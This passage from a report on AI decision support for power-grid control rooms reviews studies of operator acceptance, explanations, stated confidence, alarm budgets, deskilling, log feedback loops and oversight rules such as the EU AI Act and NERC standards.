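This result also supports a policy trained on a control room's log less than it may seem to, because both kinds of advisory came from people. A model trained on all the Shannon controllers' solutions would often have suggested what a colleague had done, and controllers accepted that kind of advice less often. The result is better evidence for modelling each operator separately.

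### Why controllers rejected themselves

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 25 per cent. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, puts the number at 61. The controllers may have been inconsistent from one week to the next, or they may have resisted advice from a machine, or from anyone.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examined these explanations in 2015 with 14 Swedish controllers. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from another controller and others from automation. The five accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so neither the label nor familiarity could have made much difference to acceptance. In a questionnaire, they rated the solutions labelled as human as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the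 same under both labels. Telling dispatchers that a policy had learned from their colleagues might similarly improve their opinion of it without changing how often they follow it, but five people are too few to settle this.

Two participants in that test said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, and one commented that they had no reason to distrust the advice. Westin and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which undergraduates used an automated diagnostic aid that was wrong in 20 per cent of cases. One group of students mostly followed the aid even when it was wrong, perhaps to find out how reliable it was. An operator who tested a policy this way on a real grid would have to carry out its mistakes.

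The other nine participants, all trainees, accepted 14 of 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that didn't. The difference is in the same direction as at Shannon, but it is only two advisories and wasn't statistically significant.

The consistency test was the most informative. Each of the 14 controllers had resolved the same conflict four times. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right, and one always turned an aircraft to the left. But 11 always had the aircraft pass in the same order. Seven steered the aircraft they controlled behind the other one every time, and four always steered it in front. A controller can therefore have a stable strategy but carry it out differently each time. Some of the replays that controllers rejected may have copied a manoeuvre without matching the controller's usual strategy.

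Behaviour cloning has the same problem, because its loss rewards matching the recorded action, not the strategy behind it. Suppose a dispatcher always relieves a certain line by sending more power along a northern route, and does this by splitting either substation A or substation B. A cloned policy treats the two splits as competing answers. To learn what she considers her own approach, the policy might need labels for routes instead of switch positions, and someone would have to find out from her that the route is what matters.

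### Models trained on controllers' decisions

The replay experiments show how people react to a perfect copy of one solution, but an actual model has to predict what a controller would do in a new situation. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Van Rooijen and colleagues, who trained neural networks on images of a traffic display and the solutions that twelve novices chose. Models trained on one person's data predicted that person's choices better than models trained on the group's combined data, and they worked best for people who were consistent. The study did not test whether professional controllers would accept such a model's advice.

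Westin and colleagues then tested such advice on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and used the data from 32 of them. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand in a simulator. Several weeks later, they received three kinds of advisory:

- The personal advisories followed the controller's own habits. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person, but there were too few data for this to work. They instead derived each controller's preferences by analysing the patterns in their solutions.
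- The group advisories came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, with 720 examples for the Italian test and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
- The optimised advisories used no data from controllers. A reinforcement learning program adjusted the settings of a conventional conflict-resolution algorithm to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

Comparing the group and optimised advisories comes closest to comparing imitation of operators with training in a simulator, although the reinforcement learning program only tuned an existing algorithm. The table shows how strongly controllers agreed with the advice in the two test scenarios.

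| Test | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden, scenario B | Personal, group | Optimised |

Controllers preferred the optimised advice in two of the four tests and the advice that imitated their group in one. These results don't fit well with the idea that people generally accept a policy more readily because it learned from people like them.

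The pattern seems to depend largely on the distance each advisory left between the aircraft. The target for optimised advisories was about 7 nautical miles in Italy and between 10 and 11 in Sweden. Controllers whose preferred distance was closer to the target generally responded better. In one Italian scenario, controllers changed the planned distance by an average of 0.54 nautical miles after an optimised advisory and 1.62 after a personal one, so the hand-derived personal rules evidently didn't always match what the controllers wanted.

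If one preference explains so much, a company may not need to imitate everything its operators do. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust some settings of a system that otherwise optimises, with separation distance the most promising. The equivalent on a grid might be the highest line loading an operator will accept after an action. A policy trained in a simulator could rank only the actions that keep line loading below 0.85 for a cautious operator and below 0.95 for another, as long as both limits met the company's security rules.

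Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into guidelines. One says that controllers are more likely to accept personalised advice, but the results are too mixed to justify stating this so firmly. Another says that basing advice on a group's preferences brings no added benefit to acceptance, which is less encouraging for imitation. The group advisories did beat the optimised ones in one Swedish scenario, but a grid company shouldn't count on its operators liking a policy trained on their combined logs.

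Personal models would be hard to train for a power grid. If 36 solutions from each controller weren't enough for simple two-aircraft conflicts, a few years of one dispatcher's remedies probably won't cover the thousands of possible topology actions.

### A card game with a learned partner

Familiar behaviour matters more when people must act together. Researchers study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A hint often means more than its literal content, so partners need shared conventions.

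Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with a rule-based agent and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred the rule-based agent. This agent was SmartBot, which uses common human conventions, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) cite the result as evidence that even state-of-the-art agents can be frustrating teammates.

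*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a similar divide across Hanabi research. Learned agents had slightly overtaken rule-based ones in performance, but people still considered the rule-based agents better teammates. Many learned agents train by self-play, playing with copies of themselves, and can develop conventions that no human partner knows. Driving policies trained by self-play had the same problem when they gave way to cars that should have waited.

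Programmers wrote SmartBot's rules by hand, so the Hanabi result doesn't show that people prefer policies trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning can also train an agent with a more familiar partner, as in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), where the learned agent trained with a rule-based agent derived from human play. Conventions matter more in Hanabi than in most grid control. When a policy recommends splitting a substation, the operator can simulate the result without guessing at an implied meaning. Conventions would matter more in coordinating switching with a neighbouring grid company, where each side has to anticipate the other's actions.

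### When familiar advice is dangerous

A recommendation that matches the operator's own idea is easy to accept and may add nothing. If a policy that imitated the operators at Landesbergen had also recommended the 2006 coupling, they might have felt even less need to run a load-flow calculation.

Suppose each situation has one right action, and an operator's first idea is wrong in 5% of situations. A policy that copies the operator perfectly always agrees, even when the operator is wrong. A second policy is also wrong in 5% of situations, but its errors are unrelated to the operator's, so both are wrong in only about one situation in 400. In about 9.5% of situations, one is right and the other is wrong, and their disagreement gives the operator a reason to check. The second policy is wrong in half of those cases, which makes it more annoying to work with than the copy, even though it is much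 more useful.

In a 2020 paper on an assistant for grid operators, Marot and colleagues explain why people may skip the check. They use a psychological theory that divides thinking into fast intuition and slow reasoning. In ordinary situations, people usually accept what intuition proposes with little further thought. This works for experts most of the time, but they may become overconfident and overlook unusual information. People also pay more attention to information that confirms their beliefs. Marot and colleagues argue that this research applies to control rooms, but they did not run an experiment on operators.

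An unfamiliar recommendation can have the opposite effect. In a 2022 paper, Marot and colleagues describe how an agent might surprise an operator by recommending an action that people would not normally take. If the operator approves the action and it works, it becomes part of their experience. This example is also hypothetical, but it is plausible because the operator can simulate the action before approving it and see why it relieves the line.

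Westin and colleagues propose a system that begins by following the operator's own strategies and departs from them gradually as trust develops, so that it eventually teaches the operator better solutions. An engineer could do this with reinforcement learning that penalises departures from an expert, by starting with a large penalty weight β and reducing it over several months.

They did not test this proposal, and it could leave operators' trust poorly calibrated. During the first months, the policy would usually recommend what operators would have done anyway, so they would learn little about how reliable it will be once it starts recommending actions of its own. If they keep accepting its advice out of habit, they will scrutinise it too little after it has changed. Westin's thesis warns more generally that a personalised system can influence trust independently of its reliability. A company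 that reduced β would at least have to tell its operators each time and show them the new policy's test results.

### Explanations

An explanation should help an operator accept good advice and reject bad advice. A designer who measures only acceptance could therefore mistake a persuasive explanation for a useful one. Westin, Borst and Hilburn note that well-designed explanations can even conceal a system's errors.

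The study in Italy and Sweden also compared three amounts of explanation. Controllers saw a line showing the recommended heading, that line plus a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both plus text that included the intended distance between the aircraft. More explanation had no overall effect on how controllers responded, though there were signs that it made responses slightly worse. Westin and colleagues think the extra detail made it easier for controllers to compare the advice with their own preferences. Controllers who wanted a very different distance could now see the mismatch, and they generally responded less favourably.

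The nine Swedish trainees also compared two displays. They said one made the reasons behind a solution much easier to understand, but they accepted advisories equally often with either. Both experiments suggest that people can understand a recommendation better without being more willing to follow it.

On a grid, a useful explanation of a recommended action would show the line loadings after the action and after the worst single outage that could follow it. Operators who see that a split would leave one line at 107% of its limit after an outage would probably reject the split more often than operators without that information. A list of earlier cases in which colleagues chose the same split could make operators less likely to reject it, because the split would look normal even though the list doesn't show that it is safe today.

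Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that explanations are most valuable when the system and the operator disagree. When time is short, controllers generally want a workable solution without having to search through layers of information. A policy trained by reinforcement learning will probably need more explanation than one that imitates operators, since it disagrees with them more often. But an imitating policy's mistakes may need explanation just as much, and operators are less likely to ask for an explanation when the advice looks familiar.

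### Stated confidence

A policy could also show the operator how likely its recommendation is to work. Marot and colleagues argue that an imperfect agent can become trustworthy if it warns people when its confidence is low, because they then know when to take over. They built such warnings into a 2021 competition, but the operator was a mathematical model, so the competition didn't measure anyone's trust.

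Engineers can't simply show operators the probability that the policy gives to its recommended action, because operators could mistake it for the chance that the action will keep the grid secure. In a cloned policy, the probability reflects how often operators chose the action, so two equally safe splits might each get 0.5 and both look doubtful. After reinforcement learning, it reflects how strongly training has favoured the action.

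A stated confidence therefore has to be based on test results. Suppose a program displays "90 per cent" beside 200 recommendations in test runs. If about 180 of them keep the grid within its limits, the figure is accurate. If only 140 do, the figure is too high and encourages operators to rely too much on the policy. Engineers can make this comparison in a simulator, but if an error in the simulator makes a bad action look safe, the stated confidence will be too high.

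Even an accurate figure may not improve reliance if operators ignore it when they are busy. Operators at Shannon accepted recommendations more often in heavy traffic, which suggests they might. To find out, researchers would have to compare operators who see the figure with operators who don't, and include some wrong recommendations in the test.

### Practice with the policy's mistakes

Operators who see only good advice can't learn when to reject it. If a policy makes ten recommendations a week and one in 200 is bad, an operator who receives them all will see a bad one about every 20 weeks. By then, accepting may have become routine. In a training simulator, the company could include five bad recommendations in one afternoon, drawn from states where the policy has done poorly in tests.

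This exercise would teach operators where the policy fails, for example after several substations have been split or when a line that was always available in training is out. It would give a false impression of how often the policy fails, so the instructors would have to state the real rate. The simulator can't demonstrate mistakes that its own errors hide, so the instructors would also need cases from the real grid, such as the coupler at Ernestinovo that was missing from the grid company's model.

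The air traffic experiments included practice runs, but they didn't compare controllers who had practised spotting bad advice with controllers who hadn't. A grid company could test this kind of training on its own operators by counting the good recommendations they reject and the bad ones they accept, before and after the training. If the training only made operators more suspicious, they would reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

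## Supervising a policy in the control room

When a policy only recommends actions, the operator on shift must judge each recommendation, notice when the policy is no longer reliable and take over in time. The control room must also keep this supervision working for years as its operators, grid and records change.

### One recommendation, step by step

Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues turned the policy that won the 2022 L2RPN competition into an assistant for operators (*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, 2023). The policy learned in the Grid2Op simulator through reinforcement learning with tree search, without operators' logs. The steps below follow their workflow, but the loadings are invented.

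1. A monitoring program compares the grid with its limits. At 16:40 it finds that a line will reach a loading of 1.04 by 17:00.
2. The policy guides a tree search through possible switching actions and short sequences of them.
3. The screen shows a ranked list. Split A would lower the highest loading to 0.86, and split B to 0.91.
4. The operator tests both in a load-flow simulation and checks the single outages. After the worst one, A leaves a line at 1.05 and B leaves it at 0.97.
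5. She chooses B, although it was lower on the list, and confirms it.
6. The split goes ahead, and the monitoring program starts again from the new state.

The assistant produces its list in less than three seconds, so most of the remaining time goes into the operator's own check. The prototype ran on a simulated grid with 118 substations. Fuxjäger and colleagues report no trial with operators, so their results don't show whether operators decide faster or better with the assistant.

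The same policy can also plan the next day, and the operator can set how strongly that plan favors switching over redispatch. The table gives averages over about 245 simulated days with congestion. Remaining congestion is relative to taking no action, and each of the other columns is relative to the plan that uses only that column's remedy.

| Preference for switching | Remaining congestion | Switching | Redispatch |
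|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The mixed plans leave the least congestion. But the setting is hard to interpret, because raising it from 0 to 0.25 removes hardly any of the redispatch, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 removes most of it. Operators would have to learn from experience what each value does.

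Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested the switching-only plans against errors in the wind forecast. They changed all wind generation by 10 per cent, or raised it by 25 per cent in one half of the grid and lowered it by the same amount in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a few made it much worse. An operator can't tell from a ranked list based on one forecast which actions are sensitive to forecast errors.

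### GridOptions at TenneT

The Dutch grid company TenneT has gone further and put a tool called GridOptions into use. It recommends topology actions for the coming day, but it isn't a learned policy. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a search over nine substations in a congested part of the 110-kilovolt grid. A program computes the flows for every arrangement with at most three open busbar couplers, discards most of the arrangements, and looks for good sequences through the day. It does this for many weightings of line loading against switching effort. It then keeps 20 to 30 strategies that differ from each other, and TenneT's usual simulator checks them.

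Calculating a new set of strategies every day turned out to be impractical because it took too long and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar strategy before using it. The first version in the control room therefore offered a fixed shortlist, which the developers planned to update about once a month after discussing new strategies with the operators. A company could do the same with a policy trained in a simulator. Operators would then get recommendations they know, one of the main attractions of imitation, without anyone training a model on their logs.

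Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. All completed the tasks, some with help, and their answers on trust and acceptance averaged 69 out of 100. Three of them, two chosen because they had done especially well, also rated the tool's usability at 92 and its workload at zero. These are good results for an interface, but the test included no poor advice, so it can't show whether the operators would have caught a bad strategy. Viebahn is also the lead author of the paper describing the tool, so this wasn't an independent evaluation.

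Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) report in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that, in April 2026, GridOptions still gave advice in one direction only. They have designed a version in which an operator could, for example, fix the arrangement of one substation and ask for a new search around it. How much of this is useful depends on the time available. A day ahead, forecasts are uncertain and operators can compare several plans. After an unexpected outage, operators know the problem but need one workable plan within minutes.

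Planning a day ahead may not need a learned policy. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, used TenneT's data to compute every best trade-off between line loading and three measures of switching effort and complexity. For one very congested day, this took under three minutes, not counting the load-flow calculations beforehand. The exact search found plans with little switching and no overload after any single outage, which an evolutionary search had missed. The method uses a simplified load flow that ignores voltage, and the operator has to limit the number of switches. Even so, the result weakens the case for using a learned policy to plan small areas a day ahead, though that case is stronger in real time and on larger grids.

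### AI4REALNET and other control rooms

AI4REALNET, a European research project with a budget of about 4 million euros, runs until March 2027. Its partners, including TenneT and RTE, are developing assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. By September 2025, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, they had built an interface that shows operators recommendations in context, trained agents by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and written an evaluation plan with 62 measures and 12 scenarios. The plan covers workload and trust as well as recovery from simulated failures and cyberattacks.

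The same report says that an imitation agent with soft labels outperformed reinforcement learning while "ensuring explainability and safety". This overstates the results, because the lead in the published tests was small and uncertain, and even the best agent usually failed to keep the grid running for the whole week.

In February 2026, the project's coordinator wrote in *AINETUS* that the partners had tested the components within the project and planned to combine them on a machine at RTE in April (Bessa, 2026). One component tries to predict when an agent is about to fail. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns that are to produce the project's results. As of October 2026, there appear to be no published results from operators using the combined system.

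Other grid companies are at a similar stage with topology tools. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, concluded in a review that current tools remain in test environments or give limited support in control rooms. It also found that their interfaces are underdeveloped and that they connect poorly to existing control systems. Automation has gone further in balancing generation and demand. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid company, uses an AI tool that decides how much balancing energy to activate and activates it without operators' approval, though they regularly check the results. This arrangement is easier to accept for balancing, where the tool can correct a small error with its next activation, than for switching, where one error can trip a line.

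### A budget for the operator's attention

A policy would be useless to the operator if it warned about everything and dangerous if it never warned. In the 2021 competition on trust, Marot and colleagues accounted for this in the scoring with an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit of the budget, which recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three.

Over a week, the recovery is 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 units. Marot and colleagues don't state the starting budget, but a policy could send 13 alarms in the week if it started full, or ten if it started empty. Because the budget is capped, a policy that starts with three units and stays silent for three days gains nothing in that time, so it can send at most nine alarms in the remaining four days. After three alarms in a row, it has to wait 16 hours to send another.

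Alarms made up 30 per cent of the score, and running the grid made up the other 70. A policy got 100 alarm points if it kept the grid running all week, and −200 if the grid failed without a valid warning. A warning was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. It scored highest at 35 minutes, which the organisers considered enough time for an operator to study the problem. The policy also had to name one of three regions, and lost a third of the points if it named the wrong one. When a policy couldn't prevent a failure, a perfect warning earned 300 more alarm points than no warning, which added 90 points to that week's combined score.

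The two best entries each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. They sent about 4.4 and 5.5 alarms a week, well under the limit, though the runner-up's budget was below one unit 10 per cent of the time. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid warnings named the right region, so an operator who followed them would usually have looked in the wrong place first. Guessing would have named the right region about three times.

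No human operator took part in the competition. An alarm budget stood in for the operator, and raising an alarm brought no help, so the grid still blacked out afterwards. The competition measured whether programs can foresee their own failures. It did not test whether 13 alarms a week is too many for a person.

Marot and colleagues also found that better policies are harder to supervise. They added a simple alarm rule, based on overloads while a line is out, to a program that never acts and to an expert program that searches for remedies. Over 24 month-long scenarios, all ending in failure, the rule gave 14 successful warnings for the first program and 10 for the second. Adding simulated outages to the rule raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The expert program solves the obvious problems itself, so many alarms are unnecessary and the remaining failures are harder to predict.

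### What each kind of policy should warn about

What triggers a warning should depend on how the policy learned, but the competition's alarm rules were the same however a policy had learned. A policy that imitates operators is least reliable in states unlike those in the log it learned from. A program can measure how far the current state is from the most similar logged states and warn the operator when that distance passes a threshold.

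That threshold has to be strict to stay within the competition's attention budget of 1.5 warnings a day. If the program checks the grid every five minutes and flags the most unusual 1 per cent of ordinary states, it sends almost three warnings a day. To stay within the budget, it can flag only about 0.5 per cent, and will miss more of the states where the policy is wrong. Unusual states tend to come in groups, so sending one warning per group would help. The program would still miss cases where the measurements look familiar but a telephone call has changed what the operator should do.

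A policy trained in a simulator can give a bad recommendation even in a state that resembles thousands of its training states, because the simulator may be wrong about the real grid. To catch this, the program should compare predictions with measurements. Suppose the simulator predicted a loading of 0.88 after a split and the measured value is 0.94. The program can repeat the simulation with the actual generation and demand. If the result is now 0.94, the forecast was wrong. If it is still 0.88, the grid model is wrong, and operators should distrust every recommendation that depends on that part of the grid.

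This comparison can run all day, even when the policy does nothing. But good predictions for the usual arrangement are weak evidence about a split that no one has tried, and the measurement for that split arrives only after the switching. A simulator-trained policy therefore also needs a warning when an action is absent from the operators' log. Policies that start with imitation and continue in a simulator need both kinds of warning, and one operator has to attend to both.

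### Losing the skill to take over

A warning is useful only if the operator can act on it. Marot and colleagues describe an "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which operators disengage from monitoring when automation is very reliable, and then don't know what the problem is or where it is if they are forced to intervene.

Operators also get less practice. Suppose 40 operators deal with 400 overloads a year, or ten each. If they accept nine recommendations in ten, each works out a remedy alone once a year. Those cases will often be the hardest, because they are the ones for which the policy produced no good remedy.

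Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, says the company's programme aims to strengthen operators' abilities over time rather than deskill them. The evaluation of GridOptions with eight operators didn't measure whether they could still find remedies without the tool, but it contains one hint that they learn from it. The operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches to use. That is a sign of skill, but it also removes a check that might reveal a change in the substation.

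If operators lose skill, the training data for a policy that imitates them will get worse, because operators provide its next round of demonstrations. A simulator-trained policy can keep improving without them, but it recommends more actions that operators have never used, and judging those actions takes more skill.

A company can keep operators in some practice by asking them to choose a remedy before they see the list, when there is time. It can also schedule shifts without the assistant, either in the control room or in a training simulator. These measures all take time that the assistant was meant to save.

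### Logs that contain the policy's own actions

Once operators follow a policy's recommendations, the resulting switching actions go into the archive with all the others. A new policy later trained on that archive partly imitates the old one.

Suppose two splits relieve a line equally well, and operators choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. A cloned policy that always recommends the most common action recommends A. If operators accept 80 per cent of its recommendations automatically and otherwise choose as before, A's share in the new log is

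0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94

B's share of the log has fallen from 30 to 6 per cent, although nothing about the grid has made B worse. If the operators' habits then shift to match the new log, the next round leaves B at 1.2 per cent. If the company later rebuilds a line and A stops working, the recent log will contain almost no examples of B.

The policy's agreement with the log would meanwhile rise from 70 to 94 per cent, which an auditor could mistake for an improvement. The policy's mistakes spread in the same way as its preferences, because an action that operators accepted out of habit looks the same in the log as one they chose.

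New log entries from a simulator-trained policy can show how the real grid responded to actions that operators hadn't tried, and engineers can use them to correct the simulator. But a policy that imitates this log will also learn any of the simulator's errors that operators failed to catch, which makes it a poor independent check on the simulator-trained policy.

Recording where each action came from helps, and a company may also want such records for audits. Deleting the accepted recommendations before training leaves a biased sample, mostly cases in which the operator disagreed. A better sample comes from randomly chosen periods in which operators work without recommendations. These could be the same shifts that keep them in practice.

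### When only some operators have AI

An operator also has to deal with the effects of other operators' policies. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a working paper in which researchers ran thousands of power grid simulations and increased the number of operators with AI. As that number rose, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected ones.

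This result comes from a simulation, and the simulated operators may adapt less well than real ones, who can telephone each other. But the mechanism is plausible, because neighbouring companies can misunderstand each other even without learned policies, as they did in 2006. The finding may favour imitation, because neighbours would recognise more of the actions of a policy trained to imitate operators, but RAND describes no comparison of training methods. With either kind of policy, companies could also share planned switching actions with each other before carrying them out.

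### Rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties for high-risk systems, though it isn't clear whether a grid control policy that only advises operators counts as one. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its recommendations, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For critical infrastructure, the 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

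Stopping a policy is less simple on a grid than on a machine, because switching it off does not undo its changes. If the policy has split five substations, they stay split, and the grid may be harder to run by hand than before. A company would need a tested way to return the grid to a familiar arrangement. The assistant built by Fuxjäger and colleagues automatically returns the grid to its default topology, but only when there is no congestion, and operators are more likely to want to stop the assistant when there is congestion.

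NERC, which sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American transmission grid, has standards for control-room staff that apply whatever software they use. PER-003 requires companies to fill real-time operating positions with certified operators. PER-005 requires companies to train these operators and verify that they can perform their reliability tasks, and it requires some companies to use simulation for emergency training. Neither standard was written for AI, and a certificate doesn't show that an operator can recognise a bad recommendation. The emergency exercises would be a natural place to test this, with the AI assistant giving wrong advice in some and switched off in others.
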